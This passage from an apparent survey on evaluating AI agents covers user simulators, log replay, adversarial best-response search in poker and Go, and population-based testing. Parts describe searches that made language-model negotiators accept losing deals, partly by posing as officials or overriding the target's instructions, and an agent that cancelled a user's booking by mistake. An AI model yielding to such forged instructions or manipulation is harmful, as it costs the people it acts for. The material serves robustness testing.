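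- Naous and colleagues prevented UserLM from ending conversations, and discarded any message longer than 25 words because long messages tended to reveal the whole problem. Real users do sometimes paste in the whole problem.
- UserLM passed on only about 76% of the information in the tasks, while GPT-4o passed on 85%. An assistant cannot meet a requirement that it never hears about.
- UserLM often added demands that were not part of the task (43.8%, against 1.1% for GPT-4o), such as a particular name for a function or a ban on certain built-in commands.

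Real people also forget details and add demands, but the experiment had no people doing the same tasks, so it cannot show whether they do so as often. A test of realism needs that comparison. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators, some of them specially trained, with 451 people doing τ-bench tasks.

Trained simulators have performed as well as much stronger general models. *MIMESIS* (2026), which builds simulators for training agents, reports that a model with 9 billion parameters scored 94.0 on RealUserSim's measure of similarity to real users, while Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6. On a broader index of simulation ability, the smaller model led by less than one point. Both scores measure how well a model imitates people, but neither shows whether an agent tested with it would get the right score.

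### Replay and a fitted bargaining opponent

Evaluators can also use records without fitting a model to them, by playing back exactly what the counterpart did, which is called log replay. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains a driving system among simulated cars that react to it, but tests the system among cars that repeat their recorded movements. This makes the test reproducible, and errors in a model of the other drivers cannot affect the result.

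A recorded counterpart cannot react to the agent being tested. If the car under test brakes where the original car did not, the recorded car behind it will drive on as before and may hit it. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) describes the need for other vehicles to react as one of the main reasons to simulate traffic instead of replaying it.

Replay fails even sooner in conversation. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who told a coding agent off for saving a change to the project too early. If a new agent waits, the recorded complaint makes no sense. Kim and colleagues tested an existing simulator that can choose when to send the recorded messages but cannot change their content or order. In 96.1% of replays, it let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in, mostly because no recorded message fitted what the agent had done.

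Their own simulator is a prompted model that works from a list of what the user wanted, what the user would accept and what led to each request, all extracted from the recording. To test whether it reacted sensibly, they replayed 89 sessions with two versions of an agent, one that repeated the actions the real user had objected to and one that avoided them. When the new simulator was used, the version that avoided those actions won 66.3% of comparisons. With the scripted simulator it won 55.6%, which was not clearly different from chance.

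Bargaining is well suited to combining replay with a fitted model, because a person's response to one offer often implies how they would respond to another. In the GLEE competition, agents bargain with a mixed pool of people, language models and simpler programs. In one of its games, two players take turns proposing how to split a pot of money, which loses value for each of them with every round. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) entered an agent that follows fixed rules and used its logs to work out which rules had helped, as they report in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*.

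In this model, each opponent is assumed to have one acceptance threshold, τ, per game and to accept any share of the pot above it. If an opponent refused 35% of the pot and later accepted 45%, τ lies between those shares. The assumption held for 93.1% of the 19,454 opponents who had both accepted and refused offers.

To estimate where in the interval τ lies, Srivastava and Aqlan fitted a logistic distribution whose centre μ(x) and spread b(x) depend on the circumstances x. These include how fast the money loses value and whether the players know how many rounds there are. The likelihood of one opponent's behaviour is the probability that τ falls within that opponent's interval:

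F(smallest share accepted | x) − F(largest share refused | x)

F(t | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − μ(x)) / b(x)))

Statisticians call such data interval-censored, because the log gives only a range for each threshold. Each opponent contributes one interval, no matter how many offers they refused, so stubborn opponents do not count more than others.

Srivastava and Aqlan fitted the model separately to three periods and tested it on held-out opponents. The average negative log-likelihood per opponent was 1.007, 1.007 and 1.019, compared with 1.165, 1.143 and 1.165 for a model that ignores the circumstances. The fitted model therefore gave a typical opponent's actual behaviour a probability of 36–37%, up from the other model's 31–32%, which is a real improvement but still leaves a lot unexplained.

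The model is needed only for decisions that the log does not determine. If a new version of the agent offers the opponent above 50%, the opponent will accept, and if it offers 30%, the opponent will refuse. Only an offer such as 40% requires a draw from the fitted distribution. For the final version of the agent, the log determined 81–100% of the opponents' decisions. The share was 72–79% for a version without the rules that tied its demands to what other players usually got, and 34–77% for versions that differed more. Reporting this share is good practice, because readers can then see how much of a result comes from records and how much from the model.

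The agent never offered an opponent more than 55% of the pot in the early rounds. Lowering this limit to 49% seemed to raise its rating by 74 points, but the gain was zero in games where the log fixed every decision. Many opponents insist on exactly half, and a smooth distribution cannot represent the sharp jump in acceptance at 50%, so the modelled opponents were too willing to take 49%. Srivastava and Aqlan did not count the gain as real, but an automatic search for the best settings would have adopted the lower limit.

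In the live competition, a version that opened by offering an even split lost 188 points per game, give or take 60. In the replay, the loss was 379 points with one set of opponents and 356 with another. The replay was therefore right that the version would lose points, but it showed about twice the actual loss. A likely reason is that the replayed opponents could not change their offers.

### Why fitted models mislead

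Many fitted models have too little data. In Hanabi, Dizdarević and colleagues also trained a two-player clone on only 1,000 games. It predicted 46% of human moves, compared with 67% for the clones trained on the full data, and averaged about 2 points out of 25 when playing with the proxies. If 5% of the refund shop's customers are strategic, 200 recorded conversations will include about ten of them. Maximum likelihood also gives every recorded action the same weight, so if conversations are equally long, the cooperative 80% of customers count sixteen times as much as the strategic 5%. A model can therefore fit the log well overall and still be wrong about the customers who cost the shop most.

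Errors also compound. When researchers measure perplexity or count correct predictions, they usually give the model the real history before each prediction (teacher forcing). In an evaluation, the model has to continue from its own earlier messages. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability ε in each turn, and a mistake puts it in a situation unlike any in the log, from which it never recovers. Over T turns, it will spend roughly εT²/2 turns in such situations, as long as εT is small. With a 1% error rate and 20 turns, that is about two turns, compared with 0.2 if each mistake affected only one turn.

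In an extreme case, the three-player Hanabi clones predicted half of all human moves correctly but lost most of their own games. A milder case comes from conversation, where Kim and colleagues' simulator scored 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to the real user when it wrote one reply, and 44.9 when it wrote three in a row.

A harder problem is that the agent under test affects which situations come up. Fitting makes σ_θ accurate, on average, for the histories that arose with the old agent, but J(π, σ_θ) depends on the histories that arise with the new one. If the old refund agent never offered store credit, the log contains no reaction to such an offer, so the model's response to one is a guess, and more data from the old agent would not help. Kim and colleagues had their simulated user ignore anything for which the recording has no evidence. For example, if the recorded user never mentioned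 comments, the simulated user will not object when a new agent fills the code with them.

The old agent can also distort what an evaluator learns about the users. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, describe how a profile drawn from a log can turn a user's annoyance with the old agent into a permanent trait, so that the simulated user keeps complaining to a new agent that has made no mistakes. This was one of ten faults they put into simulators to see whether existing realism tests would detect them. The tests, taken from four earlier projects, detected at most six of the ten. None detected a simulated user who favoured one agent over the others, and some gave higher overall scores to simulated users who accepted broken work.

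Some evidence suggests that fitted models can respond realistically to an unfamiliar agent. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which paid participants shopped for clothes with either a helpful assistant or a deliberately bad one. They fine-tuned one simulator on conversations with the helpful assistant only, and gave another simulator similar conversations from the same set as examples. When these simulators were run with the bad assistant, they showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, much as real shoppers had. A simulator given only written instructions matched the shoppers less well.

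In the same experiment, a detector trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones still recognised nearly all of the simulated ones, whichever method had produced them. Word choice alone was enough for 92% accuracy, so some of the differences may have no effect on an agent's score. Meshi and colleagues tried only one kind of bad assistant. It misunderstood requests and wandered off the subject, which the good one probably also did sometimes. An agent that does something entirely new, such as haggling over the price, would be a harder test.

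As a remedy, Carroll and colleagues suggest periodically recording people with the current agent and refitting the model. This works once enough people have interacted with the agent, but before a new version is released, the evaluator has only records from earlier versions.

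## Adversaries that search for an agent's weaknesses

The counterparts in the records never met the new agent, so they had no chance to learn what it does badly. Suppose a certain false story would get an undeserved refund from the agent nine times out of ten, and one customer in 1,000 happened to tell it last year. In an average weighted by the records, this weakness lowers the agent's success rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. If someone posts the story on a forum and 5% of customers copy it, the success rate drops by 4.5 points.

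An adversarial counterpart is a counterpart model that the evaluator optimises to make the agent do badly, or to profit at the agent's expense. The case for using one is that many real counterparts have motives and look for weak points. They try several approaches, drop the ones that fail and tell each other about the ones that work, so a weakness that was rare in the records can become common. For fun, Anthropic's employees talked its AI shopkeeper into losing money, and people with money at stake would presumably try harder. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument against testing agents with fixed lists of attacks, since a real opponent can use any profitable tactic.

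A worst-case result is also useful to an evaluator who doesn't know how common each type of customer is. An agent that succeeds at least 60% of the time with every type in the uncertainty set will succeed at least that often with any mixture of them, even if the mixture changes later. A company launching its first agent has no records to average, so this may be the only kind of guarantee it can get.

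### Worst-case value, best response and exploitability

If S is the uncertainty set, the worst-case value of an agent with policy π is

V(π) = min J(π, σ) over all σ in S

In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the agent also gets this value against the counterpart's best response, the σ that earns the counterpart the most. In other games, the best response may give the agent a different value. For example, a customer who abandons every conversation ruins the refund agent's success rate but gains nothing, while a customer playing the best response gets as many refunds as possible.

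Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent gains relative to a stated baseline. For two-player zero-sum games, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses as its baseline the value of the game, the average result a player can secure by playing optimally. It then averages the opponent's gain over the two seats.

Suppose an agent plays rock–paper–scissors for one point a game, choosing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is always to play paper, which wins half the games and loses a quarter, gaining 0.25 points per game on average. Because the value of the game is zero, this gain is the agent's exploitability. An evaluator who tried only rock and scissors would see the agent break even against rock and win on average against scissors, and might conclude that nothing could beat it.

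The strongest counterpart that any search finds is only one member of S, so the agent's score against it is at least V(π) and may be far above it. A search that finds no weakness doesn't prove that the agent has none. A weak adversary therefore produces an estimate that is too high, just as an overly cooperative simulated user does, and the mistake is harder to notice because the evaluator believes the test was hard.

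### Poker bots that looked almost equal

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em can have over 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for anyone to compute an exact best response. Developers used to compare their bots by playing them against each other, which shows only how good each bot is relative to the others. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a cheap substitute called local best response, which works as follows:

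1. At the start of a hand, it treats every pair of cards that the bot could hold as equally likely.
2. Each time the bot acts, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the probability that the bot would act that way with those cards, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.
3. On its own turn, it calculates the expected gain from each possible bet as if nobody would bet again, and chooses the best option. If every option loses money, it folds.

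The expected gain from raising by a chips is

f · P + (1 − f) · [w · (P + a) − (1 − w) · (c + a)]

P is the pot, c is the number of chips needed to stay in, f is the probability that the bot folds, and w is the probability of winning if it doesn't. The method requires the bot's strategy for every hand it could hold, which no human opponent would know. But the method makes only legal poker moves, so a true best response would win at least as much.

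In the 2016 computer poker competition, the top three bots won or lost their matches against each other by fewer than 24 big blinds per 1,000 hands. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand.) Lisý and Bowling tested two of those three and two older bots, and found that each could lose more than 3,180 big blinds per 1,000 hands to an opponent that exploited its weaknesses. A player who folded every hand would lose only 750. The least exploitable of the four, Act1, had lost its match against another of them, so the head-to-head results did not show which bot was harder to exploit.

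The experiments also show that a limited search can be badly misleading. Another bot had complete information about its cards but had prepared for only four options: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. The table shows how much different opponents won from it.

| Opponent | Big blinds won per 1,000 hands |
|---|---|
| Local best response, the bot's four options, last two rounds only | −536 |
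| Exact best response, the bot's four options | 90 |
| Local best response, 56 betting options, all four rounds | 1,607 |
| Local best response, 56 betting options, last two rounds only | 2,403 |

An evaluator who had run only the first of these tests would have reported that the bot comfortably beat its adversary. The bot's main weakness was its response to bet sizes it wasn't prepared for, and the first test included none of these. More freedom doesn't always make a search stronger, though. Against one of the older bots, the version with 56 options won 5,062 when it could bet only in the last two rounds, but only 619 when it could bet from the start, because it bet large amounts before it had much information about the bot's cards.

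### Learning a best response

Local best response depends on knowledge of poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced that knowledge with reinforcement learning, which is possible because an agent that never changes can be treated as part of its opponent's environment. Their opponent looks ahead through possible moves, guided by a neural network trained by playing against the agent. In two games small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly, the opponent found 86–97% of the true value.

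In a larger poker game, neither method was reliably better. Against a bot that always calls, the learned opponent won 69% of what a perfect opponent would have won, and local best response won 99%. Against a bot that plays at random, the learned opponent won 99% and local best response won 65%. This is a good reason to run several kinds of search and report the worst result.

Timbers and colleagues trained opponents against their own chess program, and these opponents could exploit an early version but none of the later ones. The researchers suspect that the opponent never won a game against the later versions, so it had nothing to learn from. The program was not especially strong, since without looking ahead it could not beat the lowest level of Stockfish, a standard chess program. The later versions probably seemed robust because the search for weaknesses failed, even though each experiment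 used 68 specialised chips for a day.

In Go, where players surround territory with stones, the learned opponent beat the program only because the computer scoring rules counted stones that human players would have removed as dead. People would have scored those games as wins for the program. An evaluator therefore has to check whether a weakness would exist in deployment or only under the rules of the test.

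Agents of very different strength can also be equally exploitable. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player with a single fatal flaw is exactly as exploitable as one who always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. They suggest also reporting how much training an opponent needed to find the flaw.

### The opponents that beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They could query KataGo's network to see how it would play in any position, but could not see its weights. Each opponent started from random play and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. To avoid the problem that Timbers and colleagues had met in chess, they started with weaker versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one each time the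 opponent was winning often enough.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues first trained an opponent that won 99.9% of games against the Go program KataGo playing without search, using 0.13% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then blocked that trick and trained a new opponent, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

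Amateurs can beat both of these opponents, so neither is a good Go player. Years of play against itself and strong people had done little to train KataGo to defend such rings, and its average result in those games would not have revealed the problem. Customers can't train an opponent against a shop's agent in this way, but they may not need to. Human experts learned the ring strategy from the published games and beat several superhuman programs with it, without help from a computer.

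Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to its training. The original opponent then never won, but with further training its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. Another opponent beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
- Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds in which they trained an opponent to beat it and then trained it to beat the opponent. A fresh opponent, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move. At 4,096 positions, it won only 4%.
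- They built a new Go program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. It lost 78% of games to a retrained version of the original opponent.

The defences made attacks take more effort, but training an agent to resist any one known attack took little. Resisting last year's attacks is therefore a fairly easy test for a new version of an agent, and the evaluator needs to run the search again for each version.

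The nine rounds also show that an agent can look more robust than it is. Three of the intermediate versions held up well against the opponents trained to beat them, but the final opponent beat all three. Tseng and colleagues think these versions were no more robust than the last one, and that the earlier opponents had got stuck during training.

In this experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences, so searches that use less would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, MADRID, which looks for situations in which an agent plays badly and doesn't need to train an opponent to find them.

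### Bargaining opponents that search for profit

Wang, Politi and colleagues apply the idea to language models that negotiate. They leave the target agent unchanged and look for the opponent's instructions, φ, that earn the opponent the most:

φ* = argmax E[s(φ, π)]

Here, s is the opponent's surplus (what it receives minus its costs), and E is the average over games. Nobody has to label a message as an attack or judge whether it broke a rule. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 always plays the opponent, and only its instructions change. In each of five rounds, the search produces three variants of every set of instructions in its pool, plays each variant against the target and keeps the four with the highest average surplus.

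In the ultimatum game, two players have up to ten turns to agree how to split 100 units. Each player has a cost of 30, so a deal leaves a surplus of 40. If they don't agree, both get zero. The table shows the opponent's average surplus over 20 games before the search and 20 after it, along with the target's average surplus against the optimised opponent.

| Target | Opponent before search | Opponent after search | Target after search |
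|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

Before the search, the players split the surplus of 40 almost evenly. Afterwards, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 of the 100 units, for a payoff of 5 − 30 = −25, even though it was instructed to maximise its own payoff and could have had zero by refusing. The optimised opponent earned 65, compared with 20.5 for the unoptimised one, so GPT-OSS-120B's exploitability was at least 65 − 20.5 = 44.5.

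GPT-5.2 refused more often than the other models, but the deals it accepted were nearly as bad as the worst in the table. Each deal divides 40 units of surplus, and the two players' averages add up to only 26, which implies that about 65% of the games ended in a deal. In those games the opponent must have averaged about 60 and GPT-5.2 about −20. The opponent's overall average of 39.1 is below the 40 units available, which makes GPT-5.2 look much safer, but that average includes the games without a deal.

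Wang, Politi and colleagues label their confidence intervals as intervals for the gain, but they are centred on the final surplus. For GPT-5.2, the gain was 18.85, but the published interval runs from 25.28 to 52.92, centred on the final surplus of 39.1. Subtracting the starting surplus of 20.25 gives a rough interval of 5 to 33 for the gain, though this ignores the uncertainty in the starting surplus. The gain is therefore very likely real, but its size is uncertain.

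The opponent's average surplus also rose against all six targets in an auction, a sale and a game about funding a shared project. The project cost 100 units and was worth 70 to each player. The opponent's surplus against GPT-OSS-120B rose from 14.5 to the full 70, so the target must have paid the whole cost and lost at least 30.

Wang, Politi and colleagues stress that the opponents relied mainly on negotiating tactics such as urgency and invented constraints. But their grouping of the messages shows that opponents in all four games also posed as officials or tried to override the target's instructions. Some of the measured exploitability is therefore a weakness to forged instructions rather than to hard bargaining. A company that can block such messages before they reach its agent would want to exclude them from the uncertainty set and run the search again.

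Wang, Politi and colleagues also used the worst games to repair the target models. Each model summarised its mistakes as a short list of rules, which the researchers added to its instructions. Against the same opponent, GPT-OSS-120B's average surplus rose from −25 to 7 and GPT-5.2's from −13.1 to 9.3. The Go results suggest caution, because defending against an opponent that doesn't adapt is easier than defending against one that does. Preliminary tests with newly optimised opponents went well in most cases, but a minority of the targets needed further rounds.

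### Difficult customers with honest aims

Most customers want the agent to succeed. An evaluator who searches for the simulated customer that lowers a customer service agent's performance the most will soon find one who never says what they want. Failing with that customer is not evidence of a weakness in the agent, so the search needs rules about which simulated customers are allowed.

*ChatChecker* (Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné, 2025) used no search and simply had a language model write challenging personas that were still meant to behave like people. Simulated users with these personas caused more conversation breakdowns than cooperative ones, although another language model judged what counted as a breakdown.

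*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* goes further in protecting the user's goal. Its four hand-designed behaviours are asking for services the agent can't provide, wandering off the subject, losing patience and sending incomplete messages. A tracker divides the goal into pieces of information and makes sure the user delivers all of them before leaving. If the simulator cuts a message short, the tracker marks the missing part as unsent, so the user must send it later. A language model then checks each conversation, and the simulator repeats any in which the user left something out.

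Simulated users who wandered off the subject lowered agents' success rates by 29% on average, relative to cooperative users. The experiment tested five agents on τ-bench and on MultiWOZ, an older set of travel and restaurant booking tasks. Combining difficult behaviours lowered success further. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded with 92.7% of cooperative users, at least 88% of users with any one difficult behaviour, and 76.1% of users who both wandered and sent incomplete messages. In about 70% of comparisons, nine human judges preferred these simulated users to ones that had only a written description of the behaviour. This is evidence that they are more realistic than the simpler simulated users, but the judges did not compare them with real customers.

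### StressSim

A designer can only write down the difficult behaviours they think of. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) instead uses a system called StressSim to search for them. One part of the simulated user keeps track of the goal, a second plans what to do next and a third turns the plan into a message. The search changes only the planner's instructions, separately for each task and agent.

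A conversation is valid if it meets two conditions, which language models check:

- The user states, confirms or agrees to every piece of information the agent needs before the agent supplies it.
- The user is natural, consistent, not too repetitive, willing to let the task progress and really trying to reach the goal.

The planner's score for a conversation is

R = −(1/m) Σ Sⱼ − β(1 − C)

Sⱼ is 1 if the agent completed the jth of m subtasks and 0 if it did not. C is 1 for a valid conversation and 0 for an invalid one, and β is 5. A valid conversation scores between −1 and 0, while an invalid one scores −5 or less, so the search can't improve its score by producing invalid conversations. A language model reads the best conversations so far and writes variations on their planners' instructions. The search is limited to 20 conversations per task.

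Each set of instructions gets only one conversation, so any β above 1 would rank the sets in the same order. Sharma and colleagues report slightly harsher users with β = 2 than with β = 10, but the difference is probably due to chance or to showing the scores to the model that writes the variations.

The evaluation covered three agents on 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks. The table gives pass^4, the chance that all four trials of a task succeed, under three conditions: a standard simulated user, whichever of four hand-written difficult users lowered pass^4 most, and StressSim.

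| Benchmark | Agent | Standard user | Harshest hand-written user | StressSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ | gpt-5.4-nano | 0.532 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
| MultiWOZ | kimi-k2.6 | 0.820 | 0.208 | 0.384 |
| MultiWOZ | gemini-3.8-flash | 0.916 | 0.160 | 0.620 |
| τ-bench retail | gpt-5.4-nano | 0.076 | 0.044 | 0.000 |
| τ-bench retail | kimi-k2.6 | 0.320 | 0.168 | 0.000 |
| τ-bench retail | gemini-3.8-flash | 0.320 | 0.144 | 0.100 |
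| τ-bench airline | gpt-5.4-nano | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| τ-bench airline | kimi-k2.6 | 0.200 | 0.148 | 0.072 |
| τ-bench airline | gemini-3.8-flash | 0.244 | 0.156 | 0.076 |

The 69% drop in the paper's abstract is the retail result for gemini-3.8-flash, which fell from 0.320 to 0.100. The abstract also gives a 62% drop for gpt-5.6-sol, which is not one of the three agents in the main comparison. That figure comes from a separate retail test, in which its pass^4 fell from 0.296 to 0.112.

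The ordinary success rate of gemini-3.8-flash on retail tasks fell less steeply but still substantially, from 58.8% to 38.4%. The airline results are less certain because, with 50 tasks, the standard error of a pass^4 near 0.2 can be almost 0.06. StressSim differs from the standard user in both design and search, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the search.

In one failure, the user had booked a restaurant for Sunday and then asked a short question about Monday times, meaning train times. The agent, gpt-5.4-nano, cancelled the restaurant booking and made a new one for Monday. A real customer could easily cause the same mistake.

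On MultiWOZ, the hand-written user who asked for unavailable services lowered all three agents' scores more than StressSim did. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the hand-written user preserving the goal less well, with 80% and 84% of conversations valid at the first attempt for two of the agents. But the figure was 98% for gemini-3.8-flash, which had the widest gap. The explanation is doubtful for the other two agents as well, because every score in the table comes from valid conversations only. The simpler explanation is that StressSim's search missed a serious weakness. An evaluator who relied on StressSim alone would have put the worst-case pass^4 of gemini-3.8-flash at 0.620, although the hand-written user, which was already known and apparently valid, lowered it to 0.160.

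The remedy is to include hand-written users in the comparison and report the lowest score. The lowest of several noisy scores tends to be slightly too low, so the evaluator should use fresh conversations to retest the user that produced it. A larger conversation budget may also help. In a retail test with gemini-3.8-flash, going from 20 to 40 conversations left pass^4 unchanged but lowered pass@4, the chance of at least one success in four, from 0.668 to 0.568.

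As in Go, attacks worked poorly on targets they had not been optimised against. Instructions optimised against gpt-5.4-nano lowered the retail pass^4 of gemini-3.8-flash to 0.184, while instructions optimised against gemini-3.8-flash itself lowered it to 0.100. Instructions optimised against either of these two models made no clear difference when used on gpt-5.6-sol.

### Are worst cases plausible, and how common are they?

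Critics of worst-case testing object that the counterparts it uses may be too strange to exist, and that finding a worst case doesn't show how often it will occur. Validity conditions partly address the first objection. Two people checked 100 StressSim conversations against the same rules as the automatic judge. Their agreement with it on overall validity, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect), was 0.68 and 0.84. Most of the disagreement was over whether the user had supplied all the information, a condition the judge tended to apply too strictly. The conditions are much better at excluding impossible users than at identifying typical ones, since a user can be natural, consistent and honest but still very rare.

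Validity conditions do not establish how often a failure occurs. Evaluators need records to estimate that, which is why some combine a search with a fitted model. How much the frequency matters depends on who gains from the failure. The customer whose restaurant booking disappeared wanted that booking, so customers have no reason to repeat the conversation, and its past frequency is a reasonable guide to its future frequency. A bargaining opponent who finds that an agent will accept 5 units out of 100 has good reason to try again, so a low frequency in last year's records may mean only that nobody had discovered the weakness yet.

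## Testing against many different partners

Evaluators often don't know who an agent will meet. Records describe past counterparts, and a search finds the counterpart that harms one particular agent most. Evaluators can instead test the agent with many different partners, none of which has to be an accurate model of the one it will meet.

Testing against many partners is useful because every counterpart model is inaccurate in some way, and an agent tested with only one can score well by relying on its faults. This is much harder with thirty partners built in different ways. An agent that succeeds with nearly all of them, without having practised with any, will probably cope with a new one. The evaluator also learns how much the score depends on the partner, which can't be learned from a single simulator.

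Adding partners can help more than adding conversations. Suppose an agent's success rate averages 70% over all possible partners, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points from one partner to the next. With m partners and n conversations with each, the variance of the estimated average is

0.2² / m + 0.17 / (m · n)

where 0.17 is the average variance of a single result with a given partner. Five partners with 200 conversations each give a standard error of about 9 points. Fifty partners with 20 conversations each give about 3 points for the same 1,000 conversations. This assumes that the evaluator draws partners at random from those the agent will meet, which is rarely possible before deployment. Partners that run on similar language models also tend to share faults, as Bang and colleagues found with survey answers, so the true error is probably larger.

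### No negotiator is best against everyone

If one agent were best against every opponent, any single opponent would be enough to identify it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, prove that no such agent exists in two negotiation games. In one game, a buyer with a secret budget and a seller with a secret cost bargain over a price. In the other, two players trade resources that they value differently. For any policy π in a single negotiation, there is an opponent σ such that

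J(π, σ) ≤ (1/M) · max J(π′, σ) over all policies π′

where M is the number of different messages the agent can send. To see how an agent can do so badly, imagine an opponent who agrees to a deal only after hearing one particular message. Any agent must send at least one of the M messages with a probability of 1/M or less, and the opponent may be waiting for that one.

No real buyer behaves like this, so the proof doesn't show that ordinary opponents differ enough to matter. An experiment by Liu and colleagues is better evidence that they do. They gave language models seven instructions, such as to be cunning, desperate or fair, and played each against all the others in the buyer–seller game. No instruction was consistently the best.

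The choice of opponents can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example of two seller agents. The firm agent opens with a high price and hardly lowers it, while the flexible agent opens with a lower price and reduces it gradually. The table gives each agent's average gain per negotiation, counting a failed negotiation as zero.

| Buyer | Firm agent | Flexible agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eager: accepts quickly | 80 | 55 |
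| Patient: bargains for a long time | 40 | 45 |
| Proud: leaves if the first price is too high | 10 | 40 |

Against the eager buyer alone, the firm agent wins by 25 points. With all three buyers weighted equally, the flexible agent wins 46.7 to 43.3.

### Five models and 15,000 negotiations

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models from 2025 play both buyer and seller against every model, including themselves. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 items. For 400 of them, a deal could benefit both sides. For the other 200, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so any deal would leave at least one of them worse off. The models made binding offers through tools, separately from their messages, so a program could score the results without interpreting the conversation.

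The table gives the share of the available gain that each model captured when it reached a deal, averaged over the five opponents.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

The top two models held the same ranks in both roles, but the other three changed order. Results also varied widely by opponent, which the averages don't show. As a buyer, o3 captured 61.8% of the gain against DeepSeek-V3 but only 32.3% against a copy of itself.

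The case for varied partners is even stronger in the 200 items on which no good deal was possible. As a seller, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit in 2.3% of these negotiations overall, but in 11.5% of those with o3 as the buyer. Since there were five buyers and 2.3% is one-fifth of 11.5%, GPT-4.1 must have made no such sales to the other four. The same is true of Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose rates were 9.5% against o3 and 1.9% overall. Without o3 in the pool, the test would have recorded no such sales by either seller.

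The 15,000 negotiations give precise averages for these five opponents, but five is a small sample of the opponents an agent could meet, and a sixth model might have exposed other weaknesses. All five models also worked from the same instructions, which included bargaining advice. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), the opponents varied because different people wrote their instructions. These participants came from more than 40 countries, according to MIT Sloan, and their agents played over 180,000 negotiations against each other.

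*PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, also ranks models by having them play each other. The paper argues that this makes the benchmark harder to game than a fixed exam and less likely to become too easy as models improve. However, every score can change when a model joins or leaves. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) instead tests nine language models against the same four negotiating programs. This keeps scores comparable over time, but developers can tune their agents to beat the four known opponents.

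### Held-out populations

To guard against such tuning, evaluators use a held-out population, a set of partners that played no part in the agent's development. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, measured how much difference this makes. Their population is 43 programs, or bots, from competitions held more than twenty years ago. A game lasts 1,000 throws, and a player gains one point for winning a throw and loses one for losing it.

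An agent that had trained with all 43 bots won about 220 points per game against them. When Lanctot and colleagues trained agents with 33 bots and tested them against the other ten, the agents won only 120–130 points per game, averaged over 50 ways of choosing the ten. Most of the drop is probably due to playing against unfamiliar bots, though a little may come from training with fewer bots.

Bergemann and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to negotiate by having it play repeatedly against GPT-4.1. When no good deal was possible, the trained model, acting as seller, made a losing deal with GPT-4.1 in 4% of negotiations, the same rate as before training. With o3-mini, which was not used in training, the rate rose from 4% to 6.5%. Each figure comes from 400 negotiations, so the rise could be due to chance, but testing with GPT-4.1 alone would not have shown it.

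### From Fictitious Co-Play to unfamiliar kitchens

A partner can be new to an agent and still closely resemble the ones it trained with, which matters when interpreting an influential experiment in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021). The experiment used a new training method called Fictitious Co-Play in Overcooked, the cooking game in which Carroll and colleagues had tested human proxies. The researchers trained 32 agents, each with copies of itself and from a different random starting point. They saved a version of each agent before training, halfway to its final score and at the end, then trained a new agent to work with all 96 versions. The early versions stood in for unskilled partners, and the different starting points produced different habits, such as which way to step when two cooks meet.

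Before recruiting any people, Strouse and colleagues tested the agent with three held-out populations: a human proxy made by behaviour cloning, a varied set of agents trained by self-play, and a set of untrained agents that acted more or less at random. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game, with and without the early copies in the agent's training.

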